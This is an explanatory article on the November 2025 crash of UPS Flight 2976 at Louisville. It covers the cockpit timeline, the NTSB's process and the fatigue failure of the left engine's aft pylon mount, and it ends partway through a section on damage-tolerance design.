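# The crash of UPS Flight 2976 at Louisville and the NTSB investigation

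## What should a reader know about the flight, the airplane and the NTSB?

UPS Flight 2976 was a cargo flight from Louisville, Kentucky, to Honolulu, Hawaii, that crashed within seconds of takeoff on November 4, 2025. The airplane, a three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11F, lost its left engine as the pilots raised the nose to lift off. It gained little height and came down in an industrial area just south of the airport. All three pilots and twelve people on the ground died.

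The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, began work at the site the next day. By early December 2026 it had published a preliminary report, an interim update and a large body of evidence and testimony, but no final report, so it had not yet officially determined the cause.

### The flight and its crew

UPS has its air operations headquarters in Louisville and flies several types of Boeing and Airbus freighters from there. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, published on November 20, 2025, classifies Flight 2976 as a non-scheduled domestic cargo flight under Part 121, the federal operating rules for airlines.

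Captain Richard Wartenberg was the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments, works the radio and checks the other pilot's actions. First Officer Lee Truitt was the pilot flying, at the controls for the takeoff. The third pilot, Dana Diamond, was the relief officer, who would take a turn so that the others could rest on the flight of about eight and a half hours to Honolulu. All three held the type rating required to fly the MD-11. According to the NTSB, Wartenberg had about 8,613 flight hours, 4,918 of them on the MD-11, and Diamond had about 15,250, with 8,775 on the MD-11. Truitt had more total hours than the captain, about 9,200, but only about 994 on the MD-11.

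In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 14 dead, 2 seriously injured and 21 with minor injuries. One of the seriously injured people died 51 days after the crash, according to a footnote in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 14, 2026. That makes 15 dead and 22 injured survivors. The NTSB has continued to report 23 injured, apparently still counting the person who died.

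### The airplane

The airplane, registered as N259UP, was 34 years old. According to the caption of *Aircraft Photo of HS-TME* (2021), Thai Airways took delivery of it new on July 15, 1991 and flew it as a passenger jet under the registration HS-TME. It became N259UP with UPS on June 29, 2006, which matches the registration entry in *Aircraft N259UP Data*, and flew as a converted freighter (the F in MD-11F stands for freighter). UPS had 26 MD-11s at the time of the crash.

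By then N259UP had flown about 92,992 hours and 21,043 flight cycles, each made up of one takeoff and one landing. Engineers count cycles as well as hours because much of the wear on an airplane's structure comes from repeated stress. Every takeoff and landing strains the joints that hold the engines, and metal under repeated stress can develop fatigue cracks that grow a little each time. Two short flights are harder on those joints than one ocean crossing of the same total duration, so some of the most thorough structural inspections are due after a set number of cycles, regardless of how much time has passed.

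N259UP averaged about 4.4 hours per flight over its whole life. Its flight data recorder held about 63 hours of data from 24 flights, or roughly 2.6 hours each. This small sample suggests that UPS was using the airplane on shorter trips by the end, adding more cycles per flight hour than its lifetime average.

An MD-11 has one engine under each wing and a third at the base of the tail fin. They are numbered from the left, so the left engine is No. 1, the tail engine No. 2 and the right engine No. 3. On N259UP all three were General Electric CF6s. Each wing engine hangs from a pylon, which carries the engine's weight and transmits its thrust to the airframe. Some of the airplane's other systems run through or near the pylon. The pylon attaches to the wing at a forward mount, a thrust link just behind it, and an aft mount. On Flight 2976 the aft mount failed first, and the engine and pylon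 came off the wing together.

McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from its earlier DC-10. Boeing bought the company in 1997 and became responsible for its airplanes. It is legally responsible as the holder of each airplane's type certificate, a regulator's approval of a design. The holder must monitor the design for as long as the type flies. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), the holder must report certain events to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, including significant defects in primary structure caused by fatigue or corrosion.

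The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A22WE* (2007) still lists McDonnell Douglas Corporation of Long Beach, California, as the certificate holder, ten years after Boeing bought the company. The European regulator's equivalent, EASA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet No. IM.A.210 for DC-10 / MD-11* (2024), lists The Boeing Company. But Boeing was already doing the holder's job well before 2007. Operators sent it their reports of damaged MD-11 parts, and it decided what to tell other operators.

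### How the NTSB investigates

Congress set up the NTSB to find the probable cause of accidents and recommend ways to prevent future ones. The agency can urge a regulator or manufacturer to act but cannot force them to. The NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), a guide for companies involved in an investigation, stresses that the agency is separate from both the Department of Transportation and the FAA. That separation matters here because the FAA certified the MD-11 and approved the limits for its inspections, and the FAA's own decisions are part of the investigation. The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. Career staff investigate and draft the report, and the members vote on it.

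The NTSB has only about 400 employees to handle well over a thousand aviation accidents a year, so it borrows experts from other organisations, known as parties to the investigation. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others for their technical knowledge. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System* (2025), a party may send only people with relevant technical expertise, never its lawyers, and those people report to the NTSB while they serve.

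The first organizations the NTSB admitted to the Flight 2976 investigation were UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace and two unions, the Independent Pilots Association and the Teamsters Airline Division. The parts maker Collins Aerospace had joined by January 2026. Their specialists worked in ten groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, on subjects such as structures, maintenance, materials and the two flight recorders.

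This arrangement lets companies with a great deal at stake help collect the evidence. The NTSB accepts this because nobody knows an MD-11 pylon as well as Boeing does, and it uses other rules to limit the risk. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy, but only the agency analyses the facts and determines the cause. Parties may not release investigative information without the approval of the investigator in charge, or publicly suggest that someone else was to blame. These restrictions help explain why UPS and Boeing said so little about causes for months after the crash.

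The NTSB publishes information in stages, and some of its publications are more reliable than others. A preliminary report gives early facts, with a warning on every page that they may change, and does not state a cause. The NTSB later opens the docket, a public file of factual reports, records, transcripts and images. The docket includes a transcript of the relevant parts of the cockpit voice recording, but the NTSB never releases the audio. If the agency holds an investigative hearing, it opens the docket on the first day of the hearing.

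At a hearing, witnesses answer questions under oath, first from NTSB specialists, then from the parties, then from the Board members. A hearing has its own parties, and in this case they differed from the investigation's. Boeing, the FAA, the Teamsters and UPS were parties to both. The pilots' union, GE and Collins were parties only to the investigation, and ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, a maintenance company, was a party only to the hearing. The NTSB's *Agenda, Panels & Issue Areas* (2026) lists twelve witnesses, including five from the FAA and three from Boeing. The first day covered how companies and the FAA handle reports of damage in service, and the second covered the design requirements for pylons.

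Afterwards each party may file a submission with its own proposed findings, probable cause and safety recommendations, under the regulation in CustomsMobile's *Proposed findings* (2026). A submission goes into the docket alongside the laboratory reports, but it is a company's argument about the evidence, made by people who know that the Board has yet to decide. Submissions are useful for what a party concedes and for the records it cites, but they are much weaker evidence on who should have acted.

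The final report comes last. NTSB staff present a draft at a public meeting, where the board members debate it and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. The parties to the investigation cannot intervene there. The NTSB publishes a short abstract soon after the vote and the full text some weeks later.

### Why the hearing excluded fault and liability

In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) told participants that the Board would not allow cross-examination in the legal sense, or questions about fault, legal liability or outside litigation. This restriction follows from the federal regulation in FindLaw's *Investigative hearings* (2025), under which a hearing is a fact-finding proceeding "with no adverse parties" and is not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

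Congress also barred the use of any part of a Board report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident, in a statute published on govinfo. The usual argument for such rules is that they encourage candour. Investigators need engineers to explain calculations that went wrong, and an engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the answer to a jury has reason to say as little as possible. That concern applied to this investigation by May 2026, since victims had already sued UPS, Boeing and General Electric.

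The statutory protection covers the Board's reports but does not mention testimony, and the witnesses in May spoke on a public livestream. The restriction also allowed hard questions, which Homendy said she expected to hear. An investigator could ask a UPS manager why the airline did not adopt an inspection, but not whether the decision was negligent, although the two questions draw on much the same facts. The difference is that "probable cause" in an NTSB report is a finding about how an accident happened. A court is free to ignore that finding, and a jury may never see it.

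### The investigation so far

- November 5–7, 2025: NTSB investigators reached Louisville on November 5, and the agency briefed reporters that day and on the two days after. The federal government was in a long shutdown at the time, and the team worked for weeks without pay.
- November 20, 2025: The NTSB released its preliminary report, 16 days after the crash. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported the main news in it, fatigue cracks in the structure that had held the left engine.
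- January 14, 2026: The agency issued an update on cracking in a bearing inside the aft mount, and on a 2011 letter in which Boeing had told operators about earlier failures of such bearings. In Bloomberg's *Boeing 2011 Warning May Offer Clues Into 2025 UPS Jet Crash* (2026), reporters called an update between the preliminary and final reports rare.
- April 16, 2026: The NTSB (2026) announced a two-day hearing.
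- May 19–20, 2026: The hearing took place in Washington. The NTSB opened the docket on the first morning and took it offline later that month.
- July 1, 2026: The NTSB posted the parties' submissions, among them UPS's own account of why it had not required closer inspections of the bearings.

The NTSB has been analysing the evidence and writing its report since July. On October 22, 2026, its investigation page, *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), still described its contents as preliminary and had no link to a final report.

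Estimates of when the NTSB will finish its report vary a little. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, an Associated Press story on the July submissions, expected it late in 2026 or possibly early in 2027. When the NTSB (2026) closed the hearing, it said it was trying to finish within 12 to 18 months of the accident and hoped to have answers by May 2027 at the latest. Neither date is binding. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives the agency's general target as 12 to 24 months, which a complex case or a heavy workload can change.

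## What happened on November 4, 2025?

### A change of airplane

The crew of Flight 2976 first went out to a different airplane. While inspecting the outside of it before the flight, the first officer found a fuel leak, and UPS gave the crew N259UP instead. This detail came out during the May 2026 hearing, and AVBrief's *NTSB Releases Video of UPS MD-11 Engine Separation* credits it to Will Guisbond of The Air Current, a trade publication. The leaking airplane was also an MD-11, according to CBS News. *NTSB shares video of engine falling off UPS plane* (Funk, 2026) reported that, during the preflight inspection of N259UP, the pilots joked with the maintenance team about "meeting again" so soon.

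The swap probably explains a delay that caused some confusion in the first week. Todd Inman, the NTSB board member who spoke for the agency in Louisville, told reporters that the flight left two hours late but that UPS knew of no maintenance on N259UP just before it, according to WDRB, a local television station. Observers on the ground had said that the flight waited about two hours for work on its left engine, a claim repeated in AeroInside's *UPS MD11 at Louisville on Nov 4th 2025, burst into flames*. If they were right, that work would have been an obvious place to look for a cause. Both statements are consistent with a leak on the other airplane.

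N259UP had already made two trips that morning, to Baltimore and to Ontario. It had been back in service for 17 days after more than six weeks on the ground in San Antonio for heavy maintenance. The pilots who had recently flown it told investigators they had noticed nothing wrong. Z93 Country's *UPS Flight 2976 'flew perfect' on morning of crash* (2026) quotes several of them. The captain of the Baltimore trip said the airplane needed no unusual trim, and a pilot on the Ontario trip remembered a little too much fuel aboard but no odd vibration. A pilot on a walkaround or a mechanic at the gate probably could not have seen the damage to the mount.

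The crew closed the doors at 5:02 p.m. The airplane carried about 38,000 gallons of fuel for the flight to Hawaii, or roughly 250,000 pounds at the usual density of jet fuel. The weather was good, and the airport's last observation before takeoff recorded ten miles' visibility, a temperature of 17°C, high clouds and a 6-knot wind from the southeast. At about 5:11, the tower cleared the flight to take off to the south on runway 17R, and the crew acknowledged.

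### One minute from takeoff thrust to impact

The cockpit recording ended one minute after the engine noise rose at the start of the takeoff. During that minute, the cockpit voice recorder picked up speech and other sounds, which specialists from the NTSB and the parties to the investigation later turned into a timed transcript. The flight data recorder stored about 450 parameters, including engine speeds, throttle positions and height. Airport surveillance cameras filmed the engine coming off.

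The table combines flight data from the NTSB's January 2026 update with the official transcript, as AVBrief reprinted it from another outlet, AviationCircle. Times are local. The voice recording ends at 17:13:31, the flight data ends at about 17:13:30, and the airplane's last position report came at 17:13:32. Because these times differ by a second or two, the order of two events a second apart is uncertain when they come from different recorders.

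| Time | Seconds from thrust | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:12:31 | 0 | Engine noise rises to takeoff thrust | AVBrief |
| 17:12:41 | 10 | Captain calls 80 knots | AVBrief |
| 17:12:58 | 27 | Captain calls V1 | AVBrief |
| 17:13:02 | 31 | Captain calls for rotation | AVBrief |
| 17:13:04 | 33 | Captain calls V2 | AVBrief |
| 17:13:05 | 34 | High-pitched ringing begins and lasts to the end | AVBrief |
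| 17:13:09 | 38 | Low thump | AVBrief |
| 17:13:11 | 40 | Left-engine data become unreliable; fire signal follows shortly | NTSB |
| 17:13:12 | 41 | Automatic "bank angle" alert | AVBrief |
| 17:13:22 | 51 | Captain calls for full thrust | AVBrief |
| 17:13:24 | 53 | Loud thumping | AVBrief |
| 17:13:27 | 56 | Loud crashing begins; groundspeed no longer steady | AVBrief, NTSB |
| 17:13:30 | 59 | Flight data end | NTSB |
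| 17:13:31 | 60 | Voice recording ends | AVBrief |

V1 is the speed beyond which a crew can no longer count on stopping on the remaining runway, so pilots who pass it continue the takeoff even if an engine fails. V2 is the minimum speed for a safe climb with one engine out. The captain called V1 seven seconds before the ringing began and eleven seconds before the thump, so by the time anything sounded wrong, the crew had passed the point for rejecting the takeoff. Until then, both recorders show an ordinary takeoff, with all three engines performing normally.

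Rotation is when the pilot flying raises the nose. The video shows the left engine and its pylon leaving the wing shortly afterwards, rising and passing over the fuselage. The thump in the cockpit recording at 17:13:09 is most likely the sound of the separation, because the readings from that engine failed two seconds later. The wheels probably left the runway at about the same time as the thump, since Aviation Week reports that the flight lasted 22 seconds and the recording ends 22 seconds after the thump.

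The day after the crash, former federal crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti said the engine might have torn open fuel lines as it came loose, or a fuel leak might have caught fire and burned the engine off, but it was too soon to tell (OPB, *11 dead after engine fell off UPS plane that crashed and exploded*, 2025). The flight data support the first explanation, because the left engine's fire signal reads "no fire" until just after the other readings from that engine fail. The NTSB's description of the video also supports it. The engine caught fire as it passed above the fuselage, and a second fire broke out where the pylon had joined the wing and burned until impact.

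At 17:13:11 Truitt asked what the problem was. A second later an automatic voice warned that the airplane was tilting too far to one side, and Wartenberg told Truitt three times to lower the nose. Within about two seconds he told him to raise it again, and then to hold it where it was. Lowering the nose helps an airplane keep its speed but makes it lose height, and this airplane was less than 30 feet above the ground.

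Wartenberg's call for full thrust came at 17:13:22, and Truitt answered that the throttles were already all the way forward. The flight data support him, since the throttle positions for the two remaining engines had begun to increase shortly after 17:13:11. Neither pilot mentions a fire or a missing engine in the reprinted transcript. That does not prove they were unaware of either, because they had about 15 seconds before the crashing sounds began and spent them on control of the airplane. (What those two engines delivered, and why the airplane could not climb on them, is a separate question.)

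### The repeating bell

On November 7, at his last briefing in Louisville, Inman said the voice recording captured a "repeating bell" that began about 37 seconds after the crew called for takeoff thrust and continued for 25 seconds, until the recording ended. NewsNation's *Investigators look into 'repeating bell' heard during takeoff of UPS cargo plane* reported that investigators did not yet know why it rang. According to AeroInside, the working theory was that it was related to fire. That was a natural guess because many airliners use a bell to warn of an engine fire.

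The transcript that the NTSB released six months later lists a "high pitch ringing sound" of about 6,350 hertz, but no repeating bell. The ringing starts at 17:13:05 and varies in loudness until the end of the recording. Inman's bell would have started at 17:13:06, counting back 25 seconds from the end of the recording, or at 17:13:08, counting forward 37 seconds from the rise in engine noise. No other sound in the transcript starts around then and lasts to the end, so the ringing is almost certainly Inman's bell.

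If they are, the timing is a problem for the fire theory, because the ringing started about six seconds before the left engine's fire signal changed. A fire bell should not ring before the warning system registers a fire.

Testimony at the May hearing gives a second reason to doubt it. Flying's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (2026) reports that the voice recorder picked up no fire warning. A Boeing representative explained that the MD-11 is designed to withhold the alarm during takeoff because it might distract the already busy pilots from getting the airplane safely into the air. According to a Boeing engineer quoted by Z93 Country, the airplane withholds only part of the warning. Below 400 feet, or in the first 25 seconds of flight, it suppresses the sound and the display message, but the fire handle and fuel switch still light up. (Those 25 seconds are unrelated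 to the 25 seconds of ringing.) Flight 2976 lasted 22 seconds and never came near 400 feet, so under either condition its pilots would have had the lights without the sound or message. It is not known whether they noticed the lights.

The same engineer said that an engine tearing loose would damage wiring, and that the damage alone would trigger the alarm. The recorded change from "no fire" to "fire" may therefore mark the moment the wires broke, although the video clearly shows a fire too.

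The transcript includes one warning tone, a three-note signal for a level 3 alert, the most urgent class on the MD-11. It came at 17:13:27, the same second as the first crashing sounds, which was much too late to be what Inman had described.

NTSB specialists tried to identify the ringing by turning the recording into spectrograms, images that show which frequencies are present at each moment. They had not found its source by late May, according to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. The ringing began four seconds before the thump, so it could be an early effect of the failing mount, but it could also be unrelated.

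### How high the airplane flew

Early news reports said the airplane climbed to 175 feet. The NTSB's preliminary report says it climbed no higher than about 30 feet, and Aviation Week gives the highest recorded value as 29 feet. The 175-foot and 30-foot figures come from different instruments.

The 175 feet came from flight-tracking websites, which collect the ADS-B signals that airliners broadcast continuously so that controllers and other aircraft can follow them. The altitude in these signals is based on air pressure. It assumes a standard sea-level pressure of 29.92 inches of mercury, whatever the local weather, and is normally rounded to steps of 25 feet. To get the height above the ground, you have to correct for the actual pressure and then subtract the elevation of the ground. A mistake in either step hardly matters at cruising altitude, but near a runway the error can be several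 times the true height.

The pressure at Louisville that afternoon was 30.22 inches of mercury, 0.30 above standard. Near sea level, that difference lowers the transmitted altitude by about 280 feet. The south end of runway 17R is 461 feet above sea level, so an MD-11 standing there would have transmitted an altitude of about 180 feet, or 175 after rounding. People very probably got the early figure by mistaking this uncorrected pressure reading for a height above the ground. AeroInside at first drew the opposite conclusion from ADS-B data, that the airplane "never became airborne".

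A radio altimeter instead sends a radio signal straight down and times the echo, so neither the weather nor the airport's elevation affects it. Pilots rely on it in the last seconds before landing, when a few feet matter. It measures the height above whatever is directly below, including a roof, but it is still a much better instrument for a flight this low.

A third figure, 100 feet, came from the NTSB. On November 6 Inman said that the last ADS-B report put the airplane at 475 feet above sea level, which is 14 feet above the end of the runway. The next day the agency restated this as about 100 feet above the ground. The NTSB preliminary report gives a slightly revised altitude of 481 feet above sea level, with the 100 feet in brackets. These two numbers are hard to reconcile, because the ground below the airplane would have to be 80 feet lower than the runway end. The altitude above sea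 level, taken alone, agrees quite well with the radio altimeter.

A witness in the control tower thought the airplane's speed looked normal during takeoff but its climb did not, and said it never rose above the height of the tower, about 200 feet. Another witness saw it stop climbing and begin to sink before it rolled slightly to the left.

The sources agree much more closely on speed. The flight data show a groundspeed of about 184 knots (212 miles per hour) from the loss of the left-engine readings until about three seconds before the end, and the last ADS-B report gives 183 knots.

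### From the runway to the auto parts yard

Flight 2976 was moving at 184 knots, or about 310 feet per second, when it cleared the blast fence, a barrier beyond the end of the runway that deflects engine exhaust. Its left main landing gear then struck the roof of a UPS Supply Chain Solutions warehouse on the southern edge of the airport, leaving a gash about 300 feet long. The thumping at 17:13:24 may be the gear hitting that roof. Much louder crashing began three seconds later, just as the groundspeed stopped holding steady, which suggests that the airplane lost little speed at the warehouse and hit something more solid beyond it.

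Kentucky Petroleum Recycling, south of the warehouse, stored used motor oil, heavy fuel oil, hydraulic fluid and similar liquids in a tank farm of about 288,000 gallons. The airplane tore through it and into Grade A Auto Parts, a scrapyard next door. The airplane had used very little of its fuel, which burned along with the recycled oil. Fire consumed most of the wreckage, and the rest was badly broken up.

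Aviation Week puts the crash 4,200 feet beyond the end of the runway, while AeroInside gives a distance of 0.57 nautical miles, or about 3,460 feet. Both figures could be right, because the wreckage stretched for about 3,000 feet south-southeast of the warehouse and the two publications may have measured to different points. Investigators found the left engine on the airfield with most of its pylon attached. They also recovered pieces of its fan blades from runway 17R and fragments of the mount from the grass beside the runway.

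### The emergency response

The airport closed at 5:30 p.m. and stayed closed until 7 the next morning, according to the official notices that AeroInside collected. UPS stopped sorting packages at Worldport, its main air hub. By 6:03 p.m., the airport's weather observations showed a layer of smoke at 2,800 feet covering more than half the sky.

Emergency managers told everyone within five miles of the airport to stay indoors, then cut the radius to one mile and, by the next morning, to a quarter of a mile. A host at an Outback restaurant near the airport told reporters in the OPB story that she heard a loud boom and that customers who had just sat down packed up their food and left. More than 100 firefighters worked at the site that evening and had nearly contained the fire by 10:30, so crews could start searching for victims. Police asked families not to look for relatives at hospitals and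 sent them to a reunification center at the police training academy.

The site was still dangerous three days later. Fires kept restarting in compressed paper, and crews could not simply flood them because more water or foam might disturb evidence. AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash* reported that the FBI was helping to make hazardous materials safe, that more than 100 first responders remained at the site, and that more than 500 people had taken part in the response or the investigation.

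### The missing, the injured and the dead

The cargo flight had a known crew of three, but there was no list of who had been at Grade A Auto Parts, a scrapyard open to the public, and nobody could say at first how many customers had been inside. Fifteen families reported relatives missing. By November 6 the city had accounted for six of those people, and nine were still missing.

The confirmed death toll was seven on the first evening, made up of the three pilots and four people on the ground. It had reached 11 when OPB published its story on November 5. Matthew Sweets, who had suffered severe burns, died two days after the crash, according to WDRB's *New lawsuit in deadly Louisville plane crash accuses UPS, Boeing*. On November 7 the mayor, Craig Greenberg, said 13 people were dead and nine were still missing. Some of the missing were presumably among the 13, because most of the bodies had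 not yet been identified. The mayor said on November 8 that searchers believed they had found everyone. The total rose by one more, to 14. A three-year-old child and the child's grandfather were among the dead.

Hospitals in the UofL Health network treated 15 people and had discharged all but two by the next day. The NTSB later counted 23 injured. Alain Rodriguez Colina died on December 25, 51 days after the crash.

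Published totals disagree because of his death. Reports from before Christmas give 14 dead and 23 injured, which was correct at the time, and later ones should give 15 and 22. In April 2026, an NTSB (2026) announcement of the hearing gave 11 deaths on the ground and mentioned his separately, but the NTSB (2026) notice that accompanied the agenda in May went back to 11 killed and 23 injured on the ground, without mentioning him.

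The likely explanation is that federal accident-reporting rules class an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days of the accident. Under that rule, Rodriguez Colina is still counted as seriously injured.

News organizations do not follow the rule, and most now report 15 deaths, but some still use the NTSB's injury count. Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026), for example, gives 12 dead and 23 injured on the ground, which counts him as both dead and injured.

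## How did the engine and its pylon come off the wing?

The left engine came off because the joint at the back of its pylon broke. A steel ring inside the joint had cracked and split in two, and the two metal plates that held the ring had also cracked. Both plates gave way as the airplane raised its nose to take off. NTSB investigators presented this sequence at the May 2026 hearing, though not as an official finding of cause. Witnesses from UPS and the FAA discussed the accident in the same terms.

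### The three attachments

A forward mount, a thrust link and an aft mount attach the pylon to the wing. The forward mount has two spherical bearings, one directly above the other. The thrust link (called the thrust fitting in some coverage of the hearing) is behind the lower bearing and mainly carries the engine's forward push. The aft mount holds the rear end of the pylon through a single spherical bearing.

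The forward mount and the thrust link are close together, so they do little to stop the pylon from pivoting up and down. The aft mount provides most of that resistance because it is some distance behind them. If it breaks, the pylon, still carrying a running engine, briefly pivots on the front attachments, which soon break too.

### Inside the aft mount

At the joint, a fork-shaped fitting called the wing clevis projects from the underside of the wing. A bolt runs from front to back through the arms of the fork and through a steel ball between them. A ring called the race fits around the ball, with its inner surface hollowed to match. The ball and race form the spherical bearing.

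On the pylon's side of the joint, bolts hold two separate fittings together face to face. *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds* describes them as triangular plates. At the top of each plate is a lug, a rounded end with a hole through it. The race fills both holes, so the forward lug surrounds the front of the race and the aft lug surrounds the back. In an undamaged joint, the edges of the race are flush with the outer faces of the lugs.

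Any load passing from the engine to the wing at this point goes through the lugs, race, ball, bolt and clevis, in that order.

The bearing is there partly to let the pylon tilt against the wing. It tilts slightly all the time, because the wing bends in flight and the engine's thrust changes. With a plain bolt through the lugs, each tilt would bend them. The ball turns inside the race instead, which relieves the lugs of most of that bending.

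The bearing also spreads each load between the two lugs, because an intact race is one solid ring lying across both. Cargo Facts, reporting remarks by the NTSB's lead investigator, Chihoon Shin, wrote that the bearing helps distribute loads uniformly across the structure.

A quarter-inch groove runs around the inside of the race, the ring in which the ball turns, to carry grease. The NTSB calls it a "design recess groove", and Aviation Week identifies it as a lubrication channel. The race is thinner there, and the edges of the groove concentrate stress, as a small nick does in the edge of a plastic packet. Shin told the hearing that the groove created a structural weak point, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps* (2026).

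### From a cracked ring to a lost engine

Fatigue cracks started at the edge of the groove and grew outward through the ring. The bearing's shape may explain why the metal there was under tension. A ball pressing against the inside of a hollowed ring pushes the ring outward and also pushes its front and back halves apart. An intact ring holds its halves together, and the stress is highest under the groove, where the metal is thinnest. Each flight would have stretched that metal again.

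Eventually the race broke into a front half and a back half, and only their fit inside the lugs kept them in place. Boeing told operators in 2011 that in failures on other MD-11s, the halves had slid forward and aft until they stuck out of the lugs.

A joint with a split race holds together at first because the broken ring still surrounds the ball. But each lug now has its own loose half ring. If one half slides farther than the other, or fits more tightly, the lugs no longer share the load evenly. The halves can also wedge the lugs apart. Aviation Week reported that gaps of 0.032 and 0.027 inches (about 0.8 and 0.7 millimetres) had opened between the lugs in two of the earlier failures. The load was then bending the lugs as well as pulling on them, although the bearing was meant to prevent bending.

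On N259UP, cracks grew in both lugs until the remaining metal could not carry the load. The lugs broke, freeing the rear of the pylon. The engine, still attached to its pylon, pivoted forward and up, tore loose from the front attachments and passed over the rear fuselage. It hit the ground on the opposite side of the airplane, as AviationPros reported in November 2025.

The surveillance images support the idea that the break began at the back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described flames erupting as the rear of the engine started to detach, before the engine flew up and over the wing. The fatigue cracks are also evidence against the early idea that a fire burned the engine off, because a fire in the last few seconds could not have caused them.

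### Why the joint broke at rotation

An MD-11's wing engine is below and ahead of the points where its pylon meets the wing. Its thrust tends to swing it forward and up around the forward mount. This pushes the rear end of the pylon down, and the aft mount has to hold it up. The engine's weight has the opposite effect because it is ahead of the forward mount, so it presses the rear end of the pylon up against the wing. The aft mount's lugs should therefore carry little or no downward pull when the airplane is parked, but they carry a great deal at takeoff thrust.

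Rotation adds to the pull on the lug. As the nose rises, air meets the engine intake from below and pushes the front of the engine upward, the direction in which thrust also swings it. Aviation Week reported that the engine tore away right after rotation, when tension on the cracked lug was highest.

The same leverage explains why the engine went over the wing. Once the lugs had broken, nothing resisted the engine's swing, and it was still producing thrust.

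Every takeoff puts a similar peak load on the joint, and N259UP's had withstood it at least twice earlier that day. The airplane was fuelled for Honolulu and may have needed more thrust than it had used that morning, but the recorders show nothing abnormal before the ringing began. Most likely, the cracks had grown until too little intact metal remained to withstand an ordinary takeoff.

An earlier accident began in much the same way. On May 25, 1979, the left engine and pylon of American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, broke away during rotation at Chicago, along with about three feet of the wing's leading edge. The crash killed 271 people on board and two on the ground. The NTSB concluded that mechanics had cracked a flange at the top of the aft bulkhead during maintenance by removing the engine and pylon as a single unit, supported by a forklift. On N259UP, the NTSB found no deformation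 or older fractures in the forward top flange of the aft mount, which makes a repeat of the 1979 damage very unlikely.

### What the laboratory found

The wreckage alone showed that the joint had broken through its lugs and that the bolt and the clevis had held. The broken-off tops of both lugs lay beside runway 17R, while the clevis, the bolt and the bearing were still together on a piece of the left wing at the crash site.

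The right engine, by contrast, stayed with the airplane until impact. Investigators found it at the crash site, still attached to its pylon. The right aft mount had separated from the pylon and was about 87 feet from the engine, still joined to the wing clevis. The impact probably tore the right pylon apart.

Engineers can often tell how a metal part broke by looking at the broken surface. Fatigue usually leaves a fairly flat, smooth surface, sometimes with fine lines that mark the crack's progress. Overstress leaves a rougher, torn surface because the metal breaks all at once. The NTSB's Materials Laboratory found both kinds of surface in the left aft mount. The preliminary report describes the findings on the lugs, and the January 2026 update describes those on the race. The table gives clock positions as seen from behind the mount, looking forward, so the fuselage is to the right.

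| Where the metal broke | Fatigue | Overstress |
|---|---|---|
| Race, around its whole circumference | About 75% of the surface, starting at the edge of the groove | The rest |
| Aft lug, inboard side, near 2 o'clock | Yes, starting where the hole meets the lug's front face | Yes |
| Aft lug, outboard side, near 9 o'clock | Yes, starting where the hole meets the lug's front face | Yes |
| Forward lug, inboard side, near 2 o'clock | Yes, along the hole | Yes |
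| Forward lug, outboard side, near 9 o'clock | None | All of it |

The figure for the race means only about a quarter of its cross-section was still intact when it finally split. A final break that small usually means ordinary loads broke badly weakened metal. A single violent load on an undamaged race would have left a fracture surface with nearly all overstress.

The NTSB found that fatigue cracks had started around the entire circumference of this race. A scratch or a flaw in the steel tends to start a crack in one place, so this pattern points to the groove itself. Other bearings of the same design had the same groove, and the earlier failed races that Boeing described in its 2011 letter had also cracked there.

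The cracks in the aft lug began on the side facing the forward lug. Pushing the top of the aft lug backward would stretch the metal there, and the back half of the split race could have pushed it that way. This is consistent with the split race wedging the lugs apart, although the NTSB did not draw that conclusion in either report.

The outboard side of the forward lug was probably the last of the four places to break. It had no fatigue cracks, so it was the strongest part left, and it broke from overload alone.

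Investigators also found remnants of a grease-like material between the ball and the race. This matters because a dry bearing can seize, and a seized bearing would bend the lugs even if the race were intact. The remnants are some evidence against a completely dry joint. They are not proof of good lubrication, since a bearing can contain grease that no longer reaches the surfaces that need it. This one had also been through the fire after the crash, which could have burned off or altered what was there. (UPS's records show that mechanics had lubricated the joint 17 days before the accident.)

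### What the broken surfaces cannot show

Neither NTSB report gives a date for when the cracking began. Under good conditions, a laboratory can estimate how many flights a crack took to grow by counting the fine lines on its surface, because each large load may leave one. But the count leaves out the time before the crack formed, which can be most of a part's life. It also requires clean surfaces, and the two halves of a split race may rub against each other for months. The race of N259UP then burned as well.

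The race could have split shortly before the crash or years earlier, and experience with other airplanes does not show which either. Another MD-11 had a broken race and a cracked lug after only 6,058 flight cycles, while N259UP had flown 21,043.

I think the race very likely cracked before the lugs, pending the final report, although a fatigue surface alone cannot establish that order. On at least one other MD-11, the bearing had failed and the lugs had spread apart, but an electrical test found no cracks in the lugs. There is also a clear mechanical reason why a split race would overload the lugs, and no equally good reason why cracked lugs would make a race split neatly around its groove.

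### Why the design was expected to hold

McDonnell Douglas allowed for the possibility that the lugs would crack. The FAA's rules for large airplanes require a manufacturer to plan for cracks in important structure, an approach known as damage tolerance. Engineers assume that a crack will appear, then calculate how fast it will grow under normal loads and how long it can become before the part is too weak. They then schedule inspections so that mechanics should find the crack in time, or set a limit on the part's life.

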